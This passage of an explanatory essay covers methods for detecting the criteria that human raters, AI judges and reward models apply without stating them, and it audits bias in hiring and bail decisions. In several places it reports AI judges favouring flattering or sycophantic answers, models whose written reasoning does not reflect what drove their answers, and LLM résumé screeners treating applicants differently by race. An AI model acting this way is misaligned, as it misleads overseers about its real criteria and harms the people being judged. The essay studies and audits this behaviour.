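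The most serious challenge comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), which reports five studies with 1,144 people in total. In three of them, participants made 100 choices between two homes or two films, with nine attributes of each laid out in a table. They then rated how much each attribute had mattered. For each person, the researchers correlated these ratings with weights fitted to the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in the other and 0.57 for films. When 147 decision scientists predicted the result for homes, their average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed as high as 0.80.

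About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Excluding these people, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. Morris and colleagues also showed participants' choices to other people and paid them to work out the weights. These observers scored about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, so the participants knew something about their own choices that an outsider could not infer. They may have got it from introspection or from other knowledge about themselves.

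Morris and colleagues attribute some of the older pessimism to the methods of earlier studies, which assumed that everyone adds up weighted attributes. In the study by Morris and colleagues, only 40% of participants chose that way. The others took shortcuts, such as considering only which option was better on each attribute, not by how much.

Other recent results look worse, though part of the gap comes from how researchers measure accuracy. In a study of parents' school choices, Cash (2021) found surprisingly low correlations between stated and revealed weights. Cash and Oppenheimer found an average correlation of 0.54 for homes, but they calculated each correlation across people for a single attribute, which tests whether people who say they care more about the commute really do. The figure from Morris and colleagues is also higher when people know that some attributes matter more to them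 than others, and many of those differences may be common to everyone.

Noise also lowers the correlation between stated and fitted weights. In Cash and Oppenheimer's study, the fitted weights from the two sessions correlated only 0.47 with each other, and the stated weights 0.76. By a standard formula, measurements this noisy could not be expected to correlate above about √(0.47 × 0.76) = 0.60, even if everyone had perfect self-knowledge. The ceiling is higher if people's preferences shifted between sessions, but a correlation of 0.54 is still better evidence of self-knowledge than it first appears. This is another reason to include repeated cases, since without them an analyst may mistake an inconsistent evaluator for one who lacks insight.

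### Criteria that evaluators never list

The favourable results apply best to criteria that evaluators already acknowledge. In the studies by Morris and colleagues, the table and the questionnaire named all nine attributes, so participants never had to work out which ones might have mattered. The researchers had also told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. People have little reason to hide a preference for large kitchens, but recruiters may not want to admit, even to themselves, that they favour people similar to themselves. Morris and colleagues did not test social biases and expect that people might report them less accurately. They also think an attribute may be harder to report when nobody has named it.

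A high average correlation can also hide the omission of an important criterion. Suppose a recruiter's true weights on nine attributes are 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, three zeros, and 0.5 for the university. She reports the first eight perfectly but reports a weight of zero for the university. Her stated and revealed weights correlate at 0.90, higher than the average in any of the studies, although she has left out her fourth-strongest criterion.

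Nisbett and Wilson's results are a better guide to influences that no one thinks of as a reason, such as the order of the files. But they looked for influences that people would miss, so their results don't show how common such influences are. A favoured university falls in between. It is printed in the file, and many recruiters would consider it a respectable reason, so they may well be aware that it influences them.

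If a recruiter leaves the university out of her answer to the open question in the first step but gives it 30 points on the list, she knew about the preference and either didn't think to mention it or preferred not to. If she gives it no points but her decisions show a weight of 1.2, she is either unaware of the preference or unwilling to admit it. The test can't tell which, but a model trained on her decisions would learn the same weight in both cases. Her confidence doesn't show which is true either. In the studies by Morris and colleagues, individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and people who considered themselves insightful were no more accurate.

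### Applying the written rule mechanically

If the guideline is precise enough, an analyst can run the test without asking anyone for weights. One group of raters marks only the facts the guideline mentions, and the analyst applies the guideline to their answers. Another group judges the same cases directly. If people apply only the written guideline, the two sets of results should match.

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, did this with four invented rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a code for dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. Each rule prohibited three features, such as a high sugar content in meals, and was applied to 2,000 images or comments. For each item, 20 online workers who had not seen the rule said whether each feature was present. The researchers counted a violation if a worker marked any of the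 three. Another 20 workers read the rule, said whether the item broke it and then marked the features that justified their answer.

People who judged directly found fewer violations. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. The two groups differed significantly on 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals, including 63% of the meals whose features people disagreed about.

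The format of the questions could explain some of this. Suppose an item breaks no rule, but 5% of workers wrongly mark each of the three features. If these mistakes are independent, about 14% of workers will mark at least one feature, and under the rule each of their responses will count as a violation. With a single direct question, each worker has only one chance to make a mistake. But the gap also appeared in the individual features. For 11 of the 12, people who were judging violations reported the feature less often than people who were only describing the item.

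Balagopalan and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The gap remained when they told the describing group what the judgment was for, such as deciding whether the clothes would suit an office. It made no significant difference whether they asked about compliance or violation, or whether people marked the features before or after judging.

The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt because wrongly accusing someone seems worse than misdescribing a picture. If so, leniency is an unstated criterion in all four sets of judgments. The comparison shows only that the direct judgments depart from the rule, so this explanation needs its own test. Many organisations would also want to keep leniency, and a model trained on the mechanical labels would lose it. In the experiment, such models wrongly flagged more items than models trained on direct judgments. Their accuracy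 fell by about as much as when the researchers corrupted 20–40% of the training labels.

The invented firm could run the same comparison. Clerks mark T and E in each file without seeing the applicant's university, and each counts for one point, as the recruiters say it should. All applicants with exactly one point are equal under this rule. If half of them have T and half have E, the recruiters interview 61% of those from favoured universities and 32% of the rest. This method needs criteria that a clerk can mark without much judgment. If a guideline listed "intellectual curiosity", unstated criteria could influence the clerks as much as the recruiters.

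### AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters, and these models can also describe criteria that differ from the ones they apply. They are easier to test than people because an analyst can run thousands of cases and, in a separate conversation where the model cannot see its decisions, ask how much weight it gives each criterion.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini preferences that the models could not have guessed. The researchers made up 100 decision makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and assigned each one random weights for five attributes. They trained the models on 50 choices by each decision maker, without including the weights. The models learned to choose according to those weights, and the researchers then asked them how heavily they were weighing each attribute.

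The weights the models reported correlated with those fitted to their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Versions not trained on the choices gave answers that barely correlated with these weights, so common sense cannot explain the result. When the researchers then trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the decision makers, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Accuracy also improved for preferences that the models already had, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models inspect their own workings, or whether learning a preference also teaches a model to describe it.

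Newer models seem to need less help to report the basis for their choices accurately. *Worth the Weight* compared language models with 436 people on the homebuying test that Cash and Oppenheimer devised. GPT-4o's reports were less accurate than people's. ChatGPT5, Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are more advanced, were at least as accurate as people.

These results share a limitation with those for people, because the experimenters named the attributes and the models only had to weigh them. Plunkett and colleagues point out that reporting a factor on request is different from mentioning it unprompted, and that models' written reasoning does not always reflect what influenced their answers. A judge that favours flattering answers, as general-purpose models did in the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, might correctly report the weights it gives to accuracy and clarity but never mention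 flattery.

Grading answers against a rubric also differs from choosing a home, but a developer could adapt the method of Balagopalan and colleagues to test a judge on that task. The judge would mark each rubric item in a separate conversation, a fixed formula would combine the marks, and the developer would compare the result with the judge's overall verdict on the same answer. If the verdicts favour longer or more flattering answers among those with equal marks, the judge is using something that the rubric leaves out. The developer would also need to check the marks, because an answer's tone may raise the judge's mark for accuracy.

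## Finding criteria that nobody thought to name

Comparing stated weights with revealed ones works only for attributes that someone has put in a table. The invented firm's file has a column for university, so the regression can show that the university matters. Résumés and chatbot answers have no fixed set of attributes, so an analyst who tests for length, flattery and lists may miss a preference for something else.

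Several research groups have built methods that search records of human decisions for candidate criteria. All of these methods need the full material that people judged, such as the text of both answers or a photograph of the defendant. They differ mainly in where the candidate criteria come from.

### Searching the differences between answers

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) first look at how two answers differ, and then at which one the rater chose.

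1. An *embedding* model turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Subtracting one list from the other describes how the two answers differ, but the individual numbers have no obvious meaning.
2. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network, learns to summarise this difference in 32 new numbers, called features, and to rebuild the original difference from them. It can use only about four features per pair and has to set the others to zero. That limit is what "sparse" refers to, and it pushes each feature toward one recognisable kind of difference, such as the use of emojis. A positive value means that answer A has more of the feature, and a negative value means that answer B does.
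3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature has a large value and writes a short description of what sets the answers apart.
4. Another language model gets only the description and marks which answer fits it better in 300 other pairs. The correlation between these marks and the feature's values is the description's *fidelity*. The researchers drop any feature whose correlation could be due to chance.
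5. A logistic regression then relates the feature to the raters' choices:

log odds that the rater chose A = α + βz + γℓ

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the number of words by which A is longer than B, and α is a constant. Raters often prefer longer answers, so without ℓ, anything common in long answers would appear to matter. The revealed weight is β, which Movva and colleagues convert into a change in win rate. This is how often an answer wins when it has the feature minus how often it wins when its rival has it, at equal length. A change of −31 points means that the answer with the feature wins roughly 35% of the time.

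The first four steps do not use the raters' choices. They produce a list of the dataset's *measurable preferences*, the differences on which raters had a chance to show a preference. The features that also predict the choices are the *expressed preferences*.

The distinction matters when someone designs a dataset. The raters for Community Alignment and for PRISM, another collection of conversations about values, received the same instruction. PRISM's answers, which came from 21 language models, differ in style, tone and whether they engage with a subject such as abortion at all. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers meant to reflect diverse values, and these differ more in content, such as how much they stress tradition or the environment. A developer can run this check before paying anyone to rate the answers.

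The table gives some of the expressed preferences. "Share of pairs" is how often the two answers differed on the feature.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses Markdown formatting (headings, lists, bold type) | +19 | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
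| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Uses paragraphs instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Stresses sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

Chatbot Arena (also called LMArena) and HH-RLHF record opposite preferences about refusing harmful requests. When Movva and colleagues read the Chatbot Arena pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature, they found answers that rightly refused a toxic request and lost to answers that complied. Developers commonly mix the two datasets, which means training on both preferences.

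### How much the features explain

Movva and colleagues compared their features with a reward model fine-tuned on the same data. They measured how often a model gives a higher score to a random pair in which response A won than to a random pair in which response B won. Guessing would score 50%. The reward models averaged 76.6% over five datasets, and regressions on the 32 features averaged 67.2%. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's gain over guessing. The share was 93% for Chatbot Arena but only 30% for HH-RLHF, so the features don't capture most of what a reward model can learn from HH-RLHF's raters.

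None of the 22 features with reliable descriptions for Chatbot Arena, or the 24 for HH-RLHF, concerns agreement with the user. Yet in both datasets, the raters' preference for the more agreeable answer, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured, is larger than the effect of most features on the list. One likely reason for the omission is that the features come from the answers alone, while whether an answer agrees with the user also depends on the question. Adding information about how question and answer interact improved predictions for HH-RLHF, though it made little difference on average.

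Movva and colleagues checked the features against explanations that some Community Alignment raters had written for their choices. A language model judged whether each explanation mentioned any of the roughly four features active in that pair. It found a match for 60.4% of 5,000 explanations, compared with 33.3% when the researchers substituted four random inactive features. This is good evidence that the features correspond to things people notice. But when raters mention a consideration in their explanations, they have stated that criterion. To find unstated criteria, an analyst could look for features that strongly predict choices but seldom appear in the explanations.

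A description can also be accurate but misleading. Community Alignment's raters appear to dislike sustainability, although 75% of them place themselves in the political centre or on the left. They may instead have been rejecting answers that changed the subject. In one pair, a user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer recommended renting or buying second-hand clothes for the sake of the environment. A reward model could still learn from such choices to mark down any mention of sustainability, even in reply to a question about it.

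The descriptions are also partial. Their fidelity averaged 0.33, so a phrase such as "refuses user's request" captures only some of what makes the feature large or small. Fidelity is low partly because the language model that does the marking can only answer A, B or neither. Movva and colleagues treat the descriptions as a starting point and advise reading pairs with a range of feature values.

They also tested whether the refusal feature identifies the data that make a reward model unsafe. They took the 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs with the largest values of the feature, swapped the winner and loser in each, and trained a small reward model on the relabeled data. On the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a standard test, the model's accuracy was 46.2%, compared with 8.9% for a model trained on the original labels and 25% for guessing. Its scores on other subjects, such as mathematics and following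 instructions, did not change measurably.

This is stronger evidence than a regression weight, because the researchers changed the data and the model then changed. But it shows only how the labels affect the model, not why the voters chose them. Swapping a label also removes one preference and adds an example of the opposite one, so the effect isn't due to removal alone. A reward model that scores 46.2% on the safety questions still fails more than half of them.

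### Asking a language model for the reasons

A more direct approach is to show a language model the choices and ask it to explain them. In constitutional AI, a language model judges answers by a written list of principles, called a constitution. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) instead infers a constitution from judgments that have already been made.

1. A language model reads one comparison at a time, with the rater's choice, and proposes several principles that would explain it, such as choosing the more polite answer.
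2. A clustering program groups principles that mean nearly the same thing.
3. The program keeps one principle from each group, picked at random.
4. The language model applies each remaining principle to the comparisons, saying which answer it favours or that it is not relevant. The program counts how often these verdicts match the raters' choices.
5. The program discards principles that don't help to predict the choices, or that apply to fewer than 10% of the comparisons. It ranks the rest by correct verdicts minus incorrect ones and keeps the top few.

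The researchers tested the finished list by giving it to a language model and counting how many choices the model reproduced in comparisons not used to make the list. They used GPT-4o and AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons with four human judgments each. With the original labels, the list made little difference because GPT-4o already matched most of the choices, so a good score could reflect the model's own preferences as much as the list.

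They therefore flipped every label, so that the worse answer counted as the preferred one. Without a list of principles, GPT-4o's verdicts then matched only 27% of the labels. With principles drawn from 65 comparisons, its verdicts matched 66% of the labels in 65 others. In a larger test, with 324 comparisons for each part, the verdicts matched 34% of the labels without principles and 61% with them. The principles clearly captured some of the information about the choices, but not all of it, since reversing each verdict GPT-4o gave without principles would have matched 73% of the labels in the smaller test and 66% in the larger one.

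Findeis and colleagues also used the method to look for biases. They generated 400 candidate principles from 1,000 comparisons, picked out the suspicious ones by hand, and tested those on about 13,000 comparisons. In Chatbot Arena, the answer that better fitted the description "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" won 57% of the time. Answers with numbered lists won 73% of the relevant comparisons in AlpacaEval and 72% in PRISM. Some of that advantage may come from length, because the tests examine one principle at a time and do not control for length. Findeis and colleagues also warn more generally that very different sets of principles can fit the same choices equally well.

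Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, using each method's ten strongest features or principles per dataset. With length held constant, 43 of their 50 features predicted the choices significantly, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. When they put both sets into one regression, 34 features and 21 principles remained significant, so each method had found something the other missed. The principles tended to be broad, such as answering directly and with specifics. None of them captured the Chatbot Arena voters' preference for unsafe answers or for Markdown formatting.

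The gap may come from the first step, where a language model has to explain a stranger's choice, much like the outsiders in Nisbett and Wilson's studies, who named causes that sounded plausible. Testing the candidate principles against the data can remove wrong ones, but it cannot add a correct one that the model never proposed because it seemed implausible. The 10% rule also works against rare criteria. In HH-RLHF, only 9% of pairs contained answers that differed in whether they went along with a violent or illegal request.

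*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) relies even more on plausible reasons. Without access to anyone's choices, a language model lists reasons for picking either option in many pairs and condenses them into ten or fifteen named dimensions, such as emotional depth for films. The researchers then find the direction in the embedding that corresponds to each dimension, so a preference model can learn a person's weights on these few dimensions instead of on thousands of numbers.

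Named dimensions work well when there are few choices to learn from. About 150 people each made 20 choices between films, and a similar number each made 20 choices about moral dilemmas. Ten named dimensions predicted a person's other choices better than ten random directions, by 6.8 percentage points for films and 8.1 for dilemmas.

Other participants could see what the model had inferred from each choice and correct it. In one version of the film study, they could confirm or delete each inference. These corrections did not make the predictions more accurate, but participants clearly preferred the summaries that included the corrections. An evaluator's approval of a description is therefore weak evidence that it is right. The method also has the same weakness as *Inverse Constitutional AI* for finding unsuspected criteria, because every dimension starts as a reason a language model would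 offer.

### Bail judges and the defendant's face

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, avoid this by using a predictive model to find the pattern, then asking people to name it. They studied judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, who decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. The judges jailed about 23% of defendants.

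The researchers trained one model on the charge, prior record, age and gender, and another on only the mugshot's pixels. When they combined the models, a randomly chosen jailed defendant scored higher than a randomly chosen released one 78.0% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the mugshot alone. Guessing would get 50%, so the mugshot accounts for 12.5 of the combined model's 28-point improvement, or 45%. By another common measure, the share of variance explained, it accounts for 3 of 11 percentage points, or 27%. Both figures are shares of what the models can predict, and most of the variation in the judges' decisions can't be predicted from either source.

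Even so, the quarter of defendants whose faces scored highest went to jail 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter whose faces scored lowest. The jailing rates for people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes differed by 4.8 points.

The mugshot model's predictions were mostly based on something other than race, age and the other known influences that Ludwig and Mullainathan tested. They had online workers rate the photographs for skin tone, attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. They also paid people to guess which of two defendants, matched on gender, race and age, the judge had jailed. Even with feedback, people were right only 51.4% of the time. Together with gender, race and age, these ratings and guesses explained 22% of the variation in the model's predictions. In a regression on the judges' decisions, controlling for all of them reduced the weight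 of the model's prediction only from 0.70 to 0.62.

To find out what it was, the researchers made pairs of artificial faces that differ as little as possible except in the predicted chance of jail. Real photographs would not have revealed it, because any two real faces differ in many ways that have nothing to do with the judge's decision.

1. They trained a *generative adversarial network* on the mugshots. One part produces images and the other learns to tell them from real photographs, until the images look realistic.
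2. Starting from an artificial face, a program changes it in small steps in whatever direction most raises or lowers the predicted chance of jail. It considers only images that the network could have produced, since otherwise the result would soon stop looking like a face. In one pair, the chance ran from 13% to 41%.
3. Participants saw 50 such pairs, guessed which face had the higher prediction, and learned the right answer each time. Their accuracy started near chance and reached 67% after 30 pairs.
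4. The participants then described the difference in their own words. Nearly 40% of them mentioned how well-groomed the person looked.
5. Another 343 people rated the real mugshots for grooming. Better-groomed defendants did have lower predicted chances of jail, so the participants had not simply imagined the pattern.
6. The researchers trained a new model on pairs of jailed and released defendants with equal grooming, and repeated the procedure. This time participants noticed that some faces were wider, rounder or puffier, a feature the researchers call "heavy-faced".

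Ludwig and Mullainathan asked strangers to name the criteria because researchers can read their own ideas into such images. They had also tried the procedure on a model that predicts age. Participants picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

The best-groomed quarter of defendants went to jail 5.5 percentage points less often than the worst-groomed quarter. The quarter with the heaviest faces went to jail 7 points less often than the quarter with the least heavy faces. Both features still predicted the decisions after the researchers controlled for demographics and the facial traits known from psychology. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not recognised either feature.

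Ludwig and Mullainathan used a rough calculation to test whether judges might still have been using appearance only as a sign of risk. The judges' jailing rate rose by 0.61 points for each point of predicted rearrest risk and by 0.70 for each point of the mugshot score. If the face mattered only as a sign of risk, each point of the score would have to come with 0.70 / 0.61 = 1.14 points of extra risk. Among released defendants, it came with 0.61. Nobody can observe rearrests among people in jail, but the link between score and risk would have to be nearly five times as strong for them as for released defendants to bring the overall figure to 1.14, which the researchers consider implausible.

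That makes risk an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't prove that judges respond to grooming. Judges also heard police accounts and statements in court, which are not in the data, and grooming could be correlated with something in them. In an experiment with randomly altered faces, participants playing the judge jailed less groomed and less heavy-faced defendants more often, but they were not real judges. The named features also explain only part of the mugshot model's predictions, with grooming alone explaining about 2.5% of the variation.

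### Searching the invented firm's résumés

Suppose the invented firm has kept full résumés but no column for the university, and nobody suspects that universities matter. An analyst runs a sparse autoencoder on the résumés' embeddings and gets 32 features, one of which is described as "uses a particular two-column template". Half of the applicants attended a favoured university, and 70% of these use the template, compared with 10% of the others. Applicants with the template then get an interview 56% of the time and those without it 41%, even if the two groups have equal test results and experience.

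The pattern is real, but recruiters don't care about the template, which is only a proxy for the university. Among graduates of the favoured universities, 59% get an interview whether or not they use the template. The analyst can discover this by comparing applicants from the same kind of university, but only after thinking to look at universities. An experiment that changed only the template would show that the template has no effect, even if the analyst never thought of universities.

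Searching through many features also produces false positives. If the recruiters cared about none of the 32 features and the analyst tested each at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be 81%, assuming the tests are independent. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Movva and colleagues apply it throughout, and 7 of Chatbot Arena's 22 features remain significant, compared with 29 of Community Alignment's 31.

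The correction makes real criteria harder to find. With 100 decisions from one recruiter, the university's weight would typically have a p-value of about 0.009. That is convincing if the analyst tested only the university, but it misses the threshold of 0.0016 for testing 32 features. The analyst can instead search one part of the records for possible criteria and test only the strongest few on the rest. Ludwig and Mullainathan set aside 19,009 cases, did not use them until a journal had accepted their paper, and then found broadly the same results in them.

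More records would not help if the applicants did not differ in P. If the firm had recruited only at the favoured universities, every applicant would have P = 1, and the recruiters' preference would be included in the constant, which would become −2 + 1.2 = −0.8. The preference would still exist, but no search of the résumés could find it.

A model trained on those records would not learn the preference either. If the firm later accepted applications from every university, the model would predict an 85% chance of an interview for any applicant with a good test result and experience, whichever university they had attended. The recruiters would invite such an applicant from another university only 62% of the time.

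## Counterfactual audits of evaluators and models

A clear pattern in past decisions can have more than one explanation. Recruiters may interview more graduates of one university because they like the university, or because those graduates write better cover letters. A *counterfactual audit* separates the two explanations by changing one attribute of a case, keeping the rest the same, and recording any change in the decision.

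### Design and sample size

Suppose the invented firm suspects, from a search of its records, that its recruiters favour certain universities (P). An audit would take five steps.

1. The auditor decides how to convey the attribute. Several favoured universities and several others are better than one of each, because the result then doesn't depend on a single name.
2. The auditor prepares files with every combination of test result and experience, and makes two versions of each file that differ only in the university.
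3. A random draw decides which version a recruiter sees. No recruiter sees both versions of the same file, since that would give the test away.
4. The recruiters decide whom to interview, with their usual form and in their usual time.
5. The auditor subtracts the interview rate for the other universities from the rate for the favoured ones, and calculates a 95% interval for the difference.

Random assignment keeps lenient recruiters and strong applicants about equally common in both groups. Agan and colleagues used the same method when they assigned recommenders' names to films.

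Switching P from 0 to 1 raises the chance of an interview from 12% to 31% (19 points) for applicants with neither a good test result nor experience, and from 38% to 67% (29 points) for those with only a good test result. If the four types of applicant are equally common, the average rise is about 25 points.

The number of cases the auditor needs depends mainly on the size of the gap. Let p be the average interview rate, d the gap the auditor wants to be able to detect, and n the number of cases in each arm, meaning the cases that share one version of the attribute. The difference between the two arms' rates has a standard error of about √(2p(1 − p)/n). For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, d has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives a rule of thumb:

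n ≈ 16p(1 − p) / d²

With p = 0.5, detecting a gap of 25 points requires 16 × 0.25 / 0.25² = 64 cases per arm, and detecting a gap of 5 points requires 1,600. Even for the larger gap, an audit with 64 cases per arm would probably show that the university matters but not how much, because the 95% interval would run from about 8 to 41 points.

Models are easier to audit than people. A model that keeps no memory between files can judge both versions of each file. If it also outputs a probability, the auditor can measure how much that probability changes for each file, without random noise.

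### Correspondence studies of employers

Economists audit employers by sending fictitious applications to real vacancies, a method known as a correspondence study. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. Most vacancies received eight applications, in four pairs. Each pair had one applicant with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name. The pairs went out a day or two apart to make them harder to detect. The researchers drew each applicant's age, education and work history at random, so paired applications were not identical, but these other differences averaged out over the whole study.

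Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. After small adjustments, the gap was 2.1 points. By the rule of thumb, detecting a gap that small at a contact rate of 24% requires about 6,600 applications per arm, and the study had nearly 42,000 per arm. A single company received at most about 1,000 applications, enough to reliably detect only gaps of at least 7 or 8 points. Kline and colleagues still identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, because they combined each company's result with the pattern across all 108. They expected about one of the 23 to be a false alarm.

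The average hid large differences between companies. The most discriminatory fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women had the same contact rate on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. A model trained on the pooled decisions of all 108 companies would therefore learn a small penalty for Black names and probably no preference between the sexes. A model trained on one company's decisions could learn a larger or smaller penalty, and could learn to favour men or women.

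### The double audit

To find out whether a model copied a criterion from its evaluators, the auditor has to test both on the same cases. The table shows what this *double audit* would find at the invented firm. As before, applicants from favoured universities are more likely to use a particular résumé template, which recruiters ignore. The firm trained one model on résumés that include the university and the other on résumés with the university deleted. The numbers are average changes in the chance of an interview, in percentage points, assuming plenty of training data.

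| What the auditor changes | Recruiters | Model that sees the university | Model that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | +25 | +25 | 0 |
| Résumé template | 0 | 0 | +15 |

The first model has copied the recruiters' criterion. An auditor who tested only the second model would find no preference for the universities and a puzzling preference for a template. The auditor would need the recruiters' column to suspect that the model has learned the recruiters' preference through a proxy.

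A model can also increase a criterion's effect on decisions without giving it more weight. Suppose the model has learned the recruiters' formula exactly, and the firm interviews everyone whose predicted chance is at least 50%. Switching the university then changes the outcome for every applicant with only one of T and E. Applicants with neither stay below the cutoff, and those with both stay above it. The average gap is now 50 points, twice the recruiters' gap. The auditor should therefore compare the model's probabilities as well as its final decisions.

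Bharadwaj and colleagues audited both reward models and human judges, using 100 pairs of answers for each feature and three human judgments per pair. The reward models chose the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, while the majority of judges chose it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. An audit of the reward models alone would have missed the problem with jargon, because choosing it about half the time suggests no preference. Each human figure comes from roughly 90 pairs with a clear majority, so it could be off by up to 10 points, but the gaps between models and judges are much larger.

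Reward models' consistency can't explain these results. A reward model always picks the answer with the higher score, so it applies even a slight preference every time, much like the firm's cutoff. But a model that applied the human judges' preferences this consistently would have chosen long or jargon-filled answers even less often than the judges did.

Similar averages don't show that a model copied people's criterion. Both the reward models and the people chose the sycophantic answer about half the time, yet they disagreed on 41% of the pairs. Two judges choosing at random would disagree on 50%. An auditor should therefore compare decisions case by case, preferably with those of the evaluators who supplied the training data.

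### Preferences inherited from the base model

Developers usually build a reward model by further training an existing language model, the *base model*, on human comparisons. Some of the reward model's preferences may come from the base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training reward models from two base models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, with the same comparisons and settings, so that the raters' choices could not explain any difference between the results.

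The researchers asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every word and word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. They then compared how the models ranked two sets of words from psychology, one about individual achievement, such as "success", and one about relationships, such as "love". Llama's reward models ranked achievement words higher than Gemma's did, while Gemma's ranked relationship words higher. The base models differed in the same way after pretraining, before they were trained on any human comparisons.

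With a dataset of 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped shrinking. With another dataset, the two models became close only after around 100,000 comparisons, and reward models built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both. The gap was also clear in a pair of reward models that other developers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, though their method deliberately preserves some of the base model's abilities.

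This is strong evidence that some preferences come from pretraining, at least in small models and for one-word answers. It doesn't show which reward model was closer to the raters, because nobody asked people the same questions. A developer who finds a preference in a reward model but not in its raters could repeat this experiment by changing the base model and keeping the comparisons fixed. If the preference changes, the base model is at least part of the cause. Training a chatbot against the reward model's score can strengthen the preference but, according to Shapira and colleagues, does not create it.

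### Audits of language-model screeners

Most audits of general-purpose language models that screen résumés don't compare the model with human recruiters. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) estimates how much weight language models give to applicants' attributes and proposes showing the same profiles to human recruiters.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted the employer study to 14 language models. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except for the name, and answered yes or no to a phone interview. Most pairs received the same answer twice, so only the split pairs carried information. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, said yes only to the white name in 953 pairs and only to the Black name in 443. The difference of 510 is 2.12% of all pairs. McNemar's test checks whether a fair coin could have split the 1,396 pairs so unevenly:

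(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The gap is almost the same as the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues found among employers, although Gao and colleagues give the employers' figure as 1.6.

Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training reversed an earlier preference for white names, but they didn't test this, and only one of their models dates from before 2024.

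Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found no clear gap. They tested five recent models on hiring, lending and medical triage, using ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the gap between Black and white names in yes-or-no decisions was 0.2 points, with a 95% interval within half a point of zero. Ratings for Black names were 0.047 higher on a five-point scale, but this difference was not significant after the correction.

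Both studies found that recent models don't noticeably favour white names. They differ on whether the models slightly favour Black names. A lack of data doesn't explain the difference, since the interval was narrow enough to have revealed an average gap of one point. Only one model, Qwen3.5-397B, appears in both studies. Gao and colleagues used thousands of job postings and names chosen for being racially distinctive. Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 base profiles for each kind of decision, and names that people rate as similarly competent.

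Results for gender also depend on what the auditor records. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model was more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, but recommended lower pay for her. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten audit tools to ten leading models and found that the tools generally identified different models as most biased. A firm should therefore audit the decision it plans to delegate, in the format it plans to use.

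### When an attribute signals more than one thing

Employers who respond to a name may be responding to the race, social class, age or religion it suggests. Kline and colleagues used about 500 full names for each combination of race and sex, and checked whether some first names did better than others within the same group. They found no significant differences, which suggests that employers reacted mainly to race and sex.

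*FairFund-Bench* (2026), an audit of how language models allocate charitable aid, instead used names that signal different races but that people had rated about equally competent and hardworking. Vohra and Ravikiran used the same 40 names. Matching names this way makes a gap easier to attribute to race, but it could hide part of the effect. If people think less of typical names from one group because of a stereotype, a list matched on perceived competence leaves out the names that trigger the stereotype most strongly.

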